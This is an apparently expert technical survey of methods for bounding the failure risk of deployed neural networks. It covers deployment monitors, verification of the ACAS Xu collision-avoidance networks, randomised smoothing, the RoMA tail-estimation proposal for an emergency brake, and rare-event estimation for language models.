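A manufacturer that learns some of the correct answers later, for example because people review a sample of images, can measure the risk in use. It would want to check after every new label, but an ordinary test repeated that often will eventually raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence sequences to avoid this problem. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Their monitor warns when the risk in use clearly exceeds the test risk by more than a tolerated amount. It does not warn about harmless shifts, and the manufacturer can check it as often as it likes without raising the probability of a false alarm.

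To illustrate the delay, suppose the imaginary gambler who bet against new kinds of failure now bets that the risk has risen above 1.5%. The monitor warns when the gambler's money reaches 20 times the starting sum, which again limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If the gambler chooses the best stake for the actual risk, the warning comes after about 150 labelled inputs when that risk is 4.5%, and after about 3,900 when it is 2%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves that its own method also has a shorter expected delay when the change is more harmful.

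A long record of low risk can hide a recent increase. Suppose the risk was 1% for 10,000 inputs and then jumped to 4.5%. Even without sampling error, the average since release passes 1.5% only after about another 1,700 inputs. Sequences that run backwards from the latest input give recent errors more influence. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the average since release while controlling the probability of a false alarm. When labels are scarce, prediction-powered methods use a second model to estimate the loss on every input, and use the few true labels to correct that model's average error. A poor second model makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

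Such a monitor guarantees a limit on false alarms, but not on the harm done before a justified alarm. To detect that a risk has doubled from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, it needs about 78,000 labelled inputs, on which the system makes about 16 errors. A confidence sequence can also give a valid upper limit on the average risk so far, but that limit may not hold for future inputs if they come from another distribution.

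Monitors that need no labels react faster, but they measure changes in the inputs instead of errors. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a platoon, a line of cars that follow each other closely, with a network that reads traffic signs. The monitor compares the colours of incoming images with the training data and computes a p-value for each of the three colour channels. If the smallest is 0.01 or less, the cars switch to a more cautious mode. The paper's formula requires only one channel to deviate, but part of its explanation requires all three. If one channel is enough, up to 3% of ordinary images would trigger the switch. The monitor flags a shift but does not bound the risk, and the nearly indistinguishable CIFAR-10 test sets suggest that it would miss some harmful shifts.

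### A separate estimate for each situation

If only the mix of conditions changes, a developer can estimate the risk in each condition and recombine the estimates for any new mix. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) does this with field data from networks that run without controlling the vehicle. It divides the operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy and night", and counts successes and failures in each. If the system assigns a probability of 80% to one situation and 20% to another, a failure counts as 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

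They tested an object detector on road images from the collection BDD100K:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The overall figure does not show the result in fog, which is based on only 22 people. Herd and colleagues handle small counts by adding two imaginary observations, split according to a prior. In fog, this gives a detection rate of 25.0% with a neutral prior, 21.7% with a pessimistic one and 28.3% with an optimistic one. The data contain only one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, so the neutral prior gives a detection rate of 33%. These estimates express beliefs that depend partly on the chosen prior. With δ = 5%, the exact binomial upper limit on the share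 of people missed at foggy dawn or dusk is 91%. Even this limit assumes independent trials, although several people often appear in the same image.

Misidentifying the situation also affects performance estimates. When Herd and colleagues deliberately counted some clear-day results as fog results, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved. Even a few such mistakes had a visible effect because there was so little real data.

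Replacing the estimates with exact limits would give a residual risk bound for every mix of the listed situations. With 20 situations, a limit of 10⁻⁴ in each and δ = 5% divided among them, the zero-failure rule requires about 60,000 failure-free trials per situation, or 1.2 million in total. Fog at dawn would need as many examples as clear days. The bound would still fail if the images within a situation changed, as they did in the ImageNet re-collection even though the photo site, the classes and the instructions to workers stayed the same.

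## Proofs about the network itself: the ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance networks

Formal verification treats a trained network as a mathematical formula and proves that every input in a stated set leads to a permitted output. The proof uses no test data, so a shift like the one between the two ImageNet test sets cannot invalidate it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved such statements about 45 networks built as a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones.

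### One property in words and numbers

ACAS Xu advises a drone whether to turn away from another aircraft, the intruder. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

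Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had failed, the zero-failure rule would give a risk limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per simulated encounter. Katz and colleagues considered such tests insufficient because the inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between the tested points.

One of their ten properties concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. In that situation, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". In numbers, the situation is:

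- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet;
- a direction within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead;
- an intruder heading between 3.10 and 3.14 radians from the drone's own, so almost exactly opposite;
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder.

The network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. At these speeds, two aircraft at the same altitude would meet in less than a second. This situation takes up about one forty-millionth of the volume of permitted inputs, so a million test points spread evenly over that volume would probably miss it.

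### How a solver covers every input

The solver, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the stated range for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

1. Give each ReLU unit two variables, z for the number going in and a for the number coming out. Apart from the rule a = max(0, z), the network and the property then consist of linear equations and inequalities.
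2. Use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, to find values that satisfy the linear part. Some units may break the ReLU rule at this stage.
3. Repair those units one at a time, and restore the linear constraints after each repair.
4. If a unit has needed five repairs, split the problem into two cases. In the first, z is at least 0 and a = z. In the second, z is at most 0 and a = 0. Both cases are linear.
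5. If some case has a solution that obeys every rule, it is a counterexample. If the constraints contradict each other in every case, the property holds.

A network with two units shows why splitting helps. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so adding the two ranges only gives y ≤ 2, which does not prove the property. Splitting on the first unit gives two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0, and y = x ≤ 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0, and y = −x ≤ 1. The property holds in both cases.

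Splitting on one unit also settled the other. The same happened in the aircraft networks, where splitting on about 10% of the units often settled the rest. Without this effect, 300 units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. For the approaching intruder, Reluplex needed an average of 1,240 splits per network.

Current verifiers first try to avoid splitting the problem. If the input z of a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output lies on or below the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes how tools pass such lines from layer to layer to get limits on the network's output. In the small example, the two lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1 and so prove the property without a split. If the limits are too loose, the tool splits the problem and calculates tighter lines for each part.

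### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, because a single run of the network checks a proposed counterexample. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and no known algorithm solves all instances of such a problem in a time that grows only polynomially with their size.

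The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU unit can evaluate the clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. A final unit adds up the results for all n clauses, so the network can output n if and only if some assignment of true and false values to the variables satisfies the whole formula. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the full proof adds units that force each input close to 0 or 1. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

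This result concerns the worst case, and a particular network can be much easier.

### What the solver proved and refuted

| Situation | Required output | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 out of time |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" not the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
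| Intruder ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved |
| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | out of time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted |
| Four other situations, one network each | One particular piece of advice | 4 | all proved |

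The counterexample for the previous advice "weak left" was a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table on that input, and the developers planned to retrain it. In the 35 other cases, the property was stricter than the developers wanted. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable.

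Even the proved properties only concern the network's advice. Katz and colleagues did not prove that a drone following this advice avoids a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move.

### The size of network that verifiers handle

The 41 proofs of the first property took 110 hours in total. In the field's 2026 annual competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and refuting 47.

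The competition has also grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 groups of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 groups, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear limits with splitting. Its results on five of the groups were:

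| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Networks with binary weights, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's units in a fixed state. The vision transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner, α,β-CROWN, ran out of time on more than a third of their problems. Its team had proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 problems and left out the easiest ones, so a random selection of problems would give higher success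 rates.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues warn that rounding errors mean its results are not strictly guaranteed. The organisers of the 2026 competition penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The winner's single penalty came on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

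Errors are harder to detect when nobody knows the right answer. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than any other tool. The α,β-CROWN team left out most problems with counterexamples when it assembled this group, so a false proof would be unlikely to show up. Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal having tools output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an undetected bug can make a certificate false, and the δ of a residual risk bound does not include that possibility.

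### The missing specification for images

Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a verification problem as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. The proof has to cover every input that meets the precondition, so it doesn't matter how often each one occurs. As in the proposal by Zhao and colleagues, if the answers are proved correct, the risk is at most the share of operating inputs that fall outside the precondition, but the proof gives no information about that share.

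Engineers can write preconditions for ACAS Xu because each input is a physical quantity. They have no such formula for "this image shows a pedestrian." It would have to describe every arrangement of pixel values that shows a pedestrian, in any clothing, posture and light, and exclude all others. A program that could decide this for every image would already do what the developers trained the network to do. Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate the difficulty with a real traffic sign from Alaska that would be hard to fit into any rule.

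Researchers therefore verify substitute properties, usually local robustness. This property requires that if a person has labelled an image, the network gives the same label to every image that differs from it by at most a small amount r. Local robustness has a precise definition and excludes some real failures, such as an example in the survey where changing a single pixel to green made a network read a red traffic light as green. But it covers only images close to those that somebody has already labelled.

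Other substitutes describe changes in the scene. One group of competition problems covers small camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. In another group, one network generates an image of a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the verifier checks whether another network estimates that distance correctly from the image. Of 21 such problems, the best tools proved 8 and refuted 12. A proof covers every image that the first network can generate from the stated range of numbers, but these may not include the images a real camera would record.

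### Randomised smoothing

Exact verification is too slow for many large networks, but randomised smoothing only requires running the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) established its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies, and returns the most frequent answer.

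Suppose f answers A on a noisy copy of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The following argument shows how far an adversary can move the image before g might change its answer.

1. Let S be the set of all images to which f gives the answer A. The noise around x lands in S with probability at least p.
2. Move the image by a distance r. The cloud of noise moves with it, and less of the cloud may land in S.
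3. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the probability falls most if S is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. For the noise around x to land in S with probability p, this boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
4. After the move, the boundary is closer by r, and the probability of A is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
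5. This stays above one half, so that A remains the most probable answer, as long as

r < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a distance of 1.16 allows every value to change by 0.003, which is less than one of the usual 255 brightness steps, or one colour value of one pixel to change from 0 to 1.

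Nobody knows p exactly, so the developer counts how often f answers A and computes a lower binomial limit for p. If all copies give the answer A, 688 are enough for a lower limit of 0.99, with a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even 100,000 copies that all agree raise the radius only to about 1.9. More noise also increases the radius for a given p, but it hides details that the network needs, so p usually falls.

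The certificate applies to g, not f. A manufacturer relying on it has to run the network many times for each image during operation, which may be too slow for a car.

### Where certified accuracy stands

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and whose label is proven to stay the same under any change to the image within a stated distance. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet for a distance of 0.5, and later work has improved on this.

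Exact verifiers usually limit the change in each pixel value separately. The figures below are for networks that were trained to be easy to certify and that Ladner and colleagues describe as state-of-the-art in certified robustness. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network.

| Images and permitted change per value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
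| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Making a network certifiable lowers its ordinary accuracy. A standard ResNet-18 classifies about 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 83.5% for the first network in the table. The wider network is more accurate than the first, but the verifier ran out of time on it more than twice as often, and its certified accuracy is lower.

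### From certified images to a risk limit

A proof about one image becomes part of a risk bound when the image comes from a random sample. Define the robust risk as the probability that the next input, or some altered version of it within distance r, gets a wrong answer:

R_r = P( f(x′) ≠ Y for some x′ within r of X )

The robust risk is never lower than the ordinary risk, because x′ can be X itself. To bound the robust risk, the tester draws n images from the operating distribution and counts an image as a success if the network labels it correctly and the verifier certifies it. All other images count as failures, including those on which the verifier ran out of time. The exact binomial limit then applies as in any other test.

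The first CIFAR-10 network in the table had 6,604 successes and 3,396 failures. With δ = 5%, its robust risk is at most about 35%. Its ordinary risk is at most 17.1%, based on 1,646 errors on the same images. Some of the difference comes from the verifier's time limit, which left 658 images undecided. If they were all robust, the failure rate would be 27.4% instead of 34.0%.

Randomised smoothing can also produce false certificates. If each certificate has at most a probability α of being false, the robust risk is at most the binomial limit plus α. With an α of 0.1%, the risk limit therefore cannot be below 10⁻³. Lowering α to 10⁻⁵ requires only about two thirds more noisy copies per image, because the number of copies depends on the logarithm of α.

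The robust limit holds for the distribution of the test images, as the ordinary one does, and also for every distribution that results from changing each image by at most r, even if an adversary chooses the changes. A developer who expects sensor noise smaller than r therefore doesn't have to know the noise's distribution. Randomly sampling perturbations takes less computation, but it can miss a rare one that changes the network's answer.

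The bound does not cover fog, a new camera position or a different photograph of the same object, all of which alter pixel values by far more than 2/255. The re-collected ImageNet images are not slightly altered copies of the old ones, so a robust risk limit from the old test set would not apply to them either. The required sample size also stays the same. Showing that robust risk is at most 10⁻⁴ with δ = 5% takes 30,000 images, all correctly classified and certified, and the best network in the table fails on a third of its images.

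### A regressor that never underestimates

For some regressors, developers can build the guarantee into the network. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, train a network g to replace a known function h that is too slow or too large to compute on board. They guarantee that g(x) ≥ h(x) for every input x in a bounded range. In one of their examples, h is the braking distance of an autonomous vehicle, which can be deadly to underestimate.

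The main assumption is that h is non-decreasing, which means that raising any input never lowers the result. They make g non-decreasing as well, by allowing only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions. Then they cover the input range with boxes. For each box, g at the lowest corner must be at least as large as h at the highest corner. Any input x in the box lies between the two corners, so

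g(x) ≥ g(lowest corner) ≥ h(highest corner) ≥ h(x)

A finite number of checks therefore proves the inequality for infinitely many inputs. For a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the braking distance in metres is v²/10, where v is the speed in metres per second. If a box covers speeds from 20 to 22 metres per second, g has to return at least 48.4 metres at 20, although the car needs only 40. If the box covers 20 to 20.5, g has to return at least 42.0 metres at 20.

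Smaller boxes make the estimate more accurate, but the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten gives 1,000 boxes for three inputs and 10 billion for ten. Gauffriau and colleagues reduce the number by splitting only the boxes in which h changes a lot. The method still works only for a moderate number of inputs, which rules out raw images.

This guarantee holds for each individual input, which conformal prediction cannot provide without further assumptions. Here the further assumption is that h is non-decreasing, so it cannot rise and fall again between two known points. The method also works if the developer has only a list of examples with exact values. At each point, the developer then uses the lowest known value among the examples that are at least as large in every input.

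The residual risk, here the probability of underestimating h, is zero for any operating distribution, with no δ. But the guarantee is only relative to h. If h describes braking on a dry road and the road is wet, the network can return too short a distance without underestimating h.

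## Failures too rare to sample: a 2026 proposal to certify an emergency braking network

Verifiers such as Reluplex need access to a network's weights and run out of time on many large networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate that a developer can obtain just by running the network on test inputs. Its example is an automatic emergency brake with a target of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, the threshold for critical aircraft functions. Nobody can test enough inputs to observe failures that rare, so the method fits a normal distribution to ordinary results and estimates the probability of failure from its tail, the part that covers extreme values. The proposal does not turn this estimate into a residual risk bound.

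### A limit from the regulator, a test by the developer

Levy and Perl divide certification into two stages. First, a public authority sets the tolerable failure probability ε and the range of disturbances the network must withstand. They consider ε a value judgement, like a speed limit, and want the authority to publish it before any test. In the second stage, the developer computes an upper limit on the network's failure rate, and the network passes if this limit is at most ε. An outside body can repeat the test without seeing the weights. The EU's AI Act requires residual risk to be acceptable but doesn't give a number, which the published ε would supply.

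For the emergency brake, they split ε into a budget for separate disturbances:

P( failure ) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ × P( failure | disturbance i ) ≤ ε

where wᵢ is how often disturbance i occurs. Their list contains glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. Suppose each gets a third of the budget, and one hour in a thousand involves a scratched lens. The failure probability with scratches can then be as high as 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. Sensor noise is always present, so its share allows only 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Snow is not on the list, so failures in snow add nothing to the sum, however common they are. Levy and Perl leave such conditions to a runtime monitor, which would have to recognise them.

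### How RoMA and gRoMA work

The developer's test uses two older tools. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) introduced a test for a single image, and *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended it to a whole class, such as "pedestrian".

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make many copies, often 1,000. Change each copy at random, by at most a fixed amount per pixel value.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong class.
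3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson-Darling test, which is sensitive to extreme values.
4. If they don't, apply the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score s with (s^λ − 1)/λ. Software chooses λ to bring the scores as close to normal as possible. If they fail the test again, stop without a result.
5. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. The estimated probability that a wrong class gets a confidence above a threshold t is 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ), with Φ as in randomised smoothing. If step 4 transformed the scores, transform t as well.
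6. Repeat this for many images of the class, average the results, and use Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

Levy and Katz altered a CIFAR-10 image 10,000 times and counted a wrong answer as a failure if its confidence was above 60%. The confidence scores for wrong answers had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, so the threshold was 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, giving a failure probability of about 4%. For another image, the threshold was 3.7 standard deviations above the mean after the scores were transformed, giving a probability of about 10⁻⁴.

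The threshold excludes many errors. In the first example, about half of the altered images score above 50% according to the normal curve. The network misclassifies all of these images, because a classifier's confidences add up to 1, but only the 4% above the threshold count as failures. Levy and Katz reason that a system should warn its operator when confidence is low, but a driver who needs to brake in an emergency has little time to act on a warning.

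### The sample size for 10⁻⁹

Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size for ε = 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence in advance, but they don't do the calculation. With a margin of 10⁻⁹ and δ = 1%, it gives

n = ln(1/0.01) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure rule requires far fewer images, but still 4.6 × 10⁹. These have to be different images, because noisy copies of one image provide evidence only about that image.

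The gRoMA experiment used 100 images per class and a margin of 5 percentage points, which is 50 million times the target. Even with an estimated failure rate of zero, the upper limit would be 5%. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz report that the chance of an error larger than this margin is below 0.16% for every class. But Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that the individual values can never exceed, which for probabilities are 0 and 1. With those limits, it only shows that the chance of underestimating the failure rate by more than the margin is at most

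e^(−2 × 100 × 0.05²) = 61%

They obtained the smaller figure by assuming that the values lie within five standard deviations of their average, as nearly all values of a normal distribution do. The 2021 experiments cast doubt on this assumption. For aeroplanes, the average share of altered copies without a failure was 99.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. Since no share can exceed 100%, the distribution must be strongly lopsided, with a few images far below the rest.

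Hoeffding's inequality also accounts only for the choice of images. It treats each image's failure probability as known, but RoMA estimates that probability from a fitted curve, so any error in the curve carries over into the average.

### Six standard deviations from the mean

A normally distributed score has a probability of about 10⁻⁹ of falling more than six standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 such scores is usually a little over three standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is usually a little under four. Samples of these sizes therefore give the Anderson-Darling test no data in the region that determines the failure probability.

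Suppose a network's scores follow a normal curve perfectly, except that one altered copy in 100,000 gets a confident wrong answer. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 99% chance of containing no such case, and a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance. RoMA could then report a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ when the true value is 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times as high. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and that the method would then certify an unsafe system.

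Even if the scores are exactly normal, small errors in the fit matter at this distance. With 1,000 copies, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 2%. If the estimate is 2% too low, the true failure probability is about twice the reported one.

Many images fail the normality test even in the range that the test can check. In the 2021 experiments, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had normally distributed scores before transformation. With transformation, RoMA completed 82% of its runs in one experiment and 90% in another. For the remaining cases, Levy and Perl suggest exhaustive testing or narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores become normal. The excluded disturbances still occur in use, however, and Levy and Perl want the certificate to list them.

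### Errors outside the certificate

gRoMA skips every image that the network gets wrong before any alteration. The network in the 2023 experiment had a test accuracy of 93.7%, so it misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images. The failure rates that gRoMA measured were between 0.09% and 0.48%. The errors it left out were thus more than ten times as common as those it measured. For the emergency brake, Levy and Perl also sample only correctly classified images. If the network never detects pedestrians in dark clothing, the certificate is unaffected.

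The target is a rate per hour, whereas RoMA estimates a probability per altered image. At ten images a second, an hour contains 36,000 images. If a single failure could cause harm, the probability per image would have to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, which corresponds to 7.5 standard deviations from the mean. The requirement is looser if the brake can tolerate a few missed images, but Levy and Perl give no method for converting the probability per image into a rate per hour.

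The paper presents the braking study as a proof of concept and reports no measured failure rates. According to the paper, a full validation would require certifying a deployed system and repeating the certification after software updates.

### Agreement within one percentage point

As evidence of accuracy, Levy and Perl cite experiments in which RoMA came within 1% of exact results. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared it with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space into regions and calculates exactly what share of it violates a property. Exact Count finished on six small synthetic networks:

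| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

The largest difference is one percentage point, ten million times the target of 10⁻⁹. At failure rates this high, counting failures among 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by half a point or less, so the comparison doesn't test the tail of the curve. Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours on five problems with ACAS Xu networks, so there are no exact values to compare with RoMA's estimated failure rates of 0.8% to 2.8% on those problems.

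Levy, Ashrov and Katz also tested two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, trained to label sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normal even after transformation, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost in such cases. The estimated shares of correct answers, 94.44% and 93.94%, were still close to the 94.61% and 93.84% from an exhaustive test, though these again correspond to failure rates of about 6%.

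### Other ways to reach rare failures

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to occur in ordinary samples:

| Method | How it reaches rare failures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | tests enough random inputs | bound |
| Importance sampling | draws failures more often and corrects for this | estimate, or a bound if a proof shows where failures can occur |
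| Multilevel splitting | breaks one rare event into several common steps | estimate |
| Extrapolation from activations | fits a distribution to numbers inside the network | estimate |
| Extreme-value extrapolation | extends a trend among the riskiest inputs | estimate |

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared estimates from such methods with known answers. The task was to estimate how often a small language model, given random strings of tokens, would choose a particular token next. To get reference values, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input. They then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and limited each method to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce a useful estimate.

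One of Wu and Hilton's methods resembles RoMA's central step. It fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, then uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the target has the highest logit. Even after they adjusted the formula using the known probabilities, it was barely better than using the same well-chosen estimate for every token. Unlike RoMA, the method has no normality test or transformation, so the result is only indirect evidence against RoMA.

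A second method also uses activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. It splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. The method did better than the normal curve but worse than importance sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) avoids sampling, but its method has good guarantees only for untrained networks with random weights.

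Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that makes failures common, then uses importance weighting to get back to the original distribution p:

P( failure ) = average over q of [ p(x)/q(x) if x fails, otherwise 0 ]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs drawn from q fail, and each failing input is 10⁸ times as likely under q as under p. The estimated failure probability under p is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁹. This estimate is correct on average if q can produce every failing input, but if q almost never produces one kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, without warning. Levy and Katz object that a few samples with large weights can also distort it.

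Importance sampling can give a bound if a proof restricts where failures can occur, but nobody has such a proof for camera images. If a verifier had shown that all failures lie in a region with a probability of 10⁻⁶, the developer could sample only from that region. About 4,600 trials without a failure would bound the risk inside it at 10⁻³ with 99% confidence, and therefore the overall risk at 10⁻⁹.

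*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a given question. The samples come from a second model that gives such answers more often.

Importance sampling came out best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but it often gave an estimate of exactly zero, because the search found no input that produced the token. They corrected the estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody has those probabilities in a real application. They propose a score that can handle estimates of zero, and use multilevel splitting on the model's activations:

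P( s ≥ L_K ) = P( s ≥ L₁ ) × P( s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁ ) × … × P( s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1} )

Here s measures how close an activation is to producing the target token, and the levels L rise towards that event. At each level, the method discards the samples below it, copies the others and varies the copies. If each of nine steps has a probability of one tenth, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁹.

When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did better than recombining activations on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, recombining did better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency is useful for safety, but no theorem guarantees it for other models. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified bounds, partly because some sampled activations may not correspond to any real text.

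Splitting also requires a good measure of closeness to failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why such a measure is hard to find for language models. The ideal measure would be the probability that an unfinished answer will end in failure, but before the first token, that is the probability the researcher wants to estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) directs more of the sampling to unfinished answers that look more likely to reach the rare event, and describes rare-event analysis of language models as still at an early stage.

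Extreme-value extrapolation uses only the riskiest inputs in a sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability p that a model gives a particular harmful answer to each question. They fit a trend to the ten highest values, assuming that −log p for the riskiest of n questions falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. If the riskiest of 100 questions has p = 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the riskiest of 10,000 questions and about 10⁻³·⁴ for the riskiest of 100,000.

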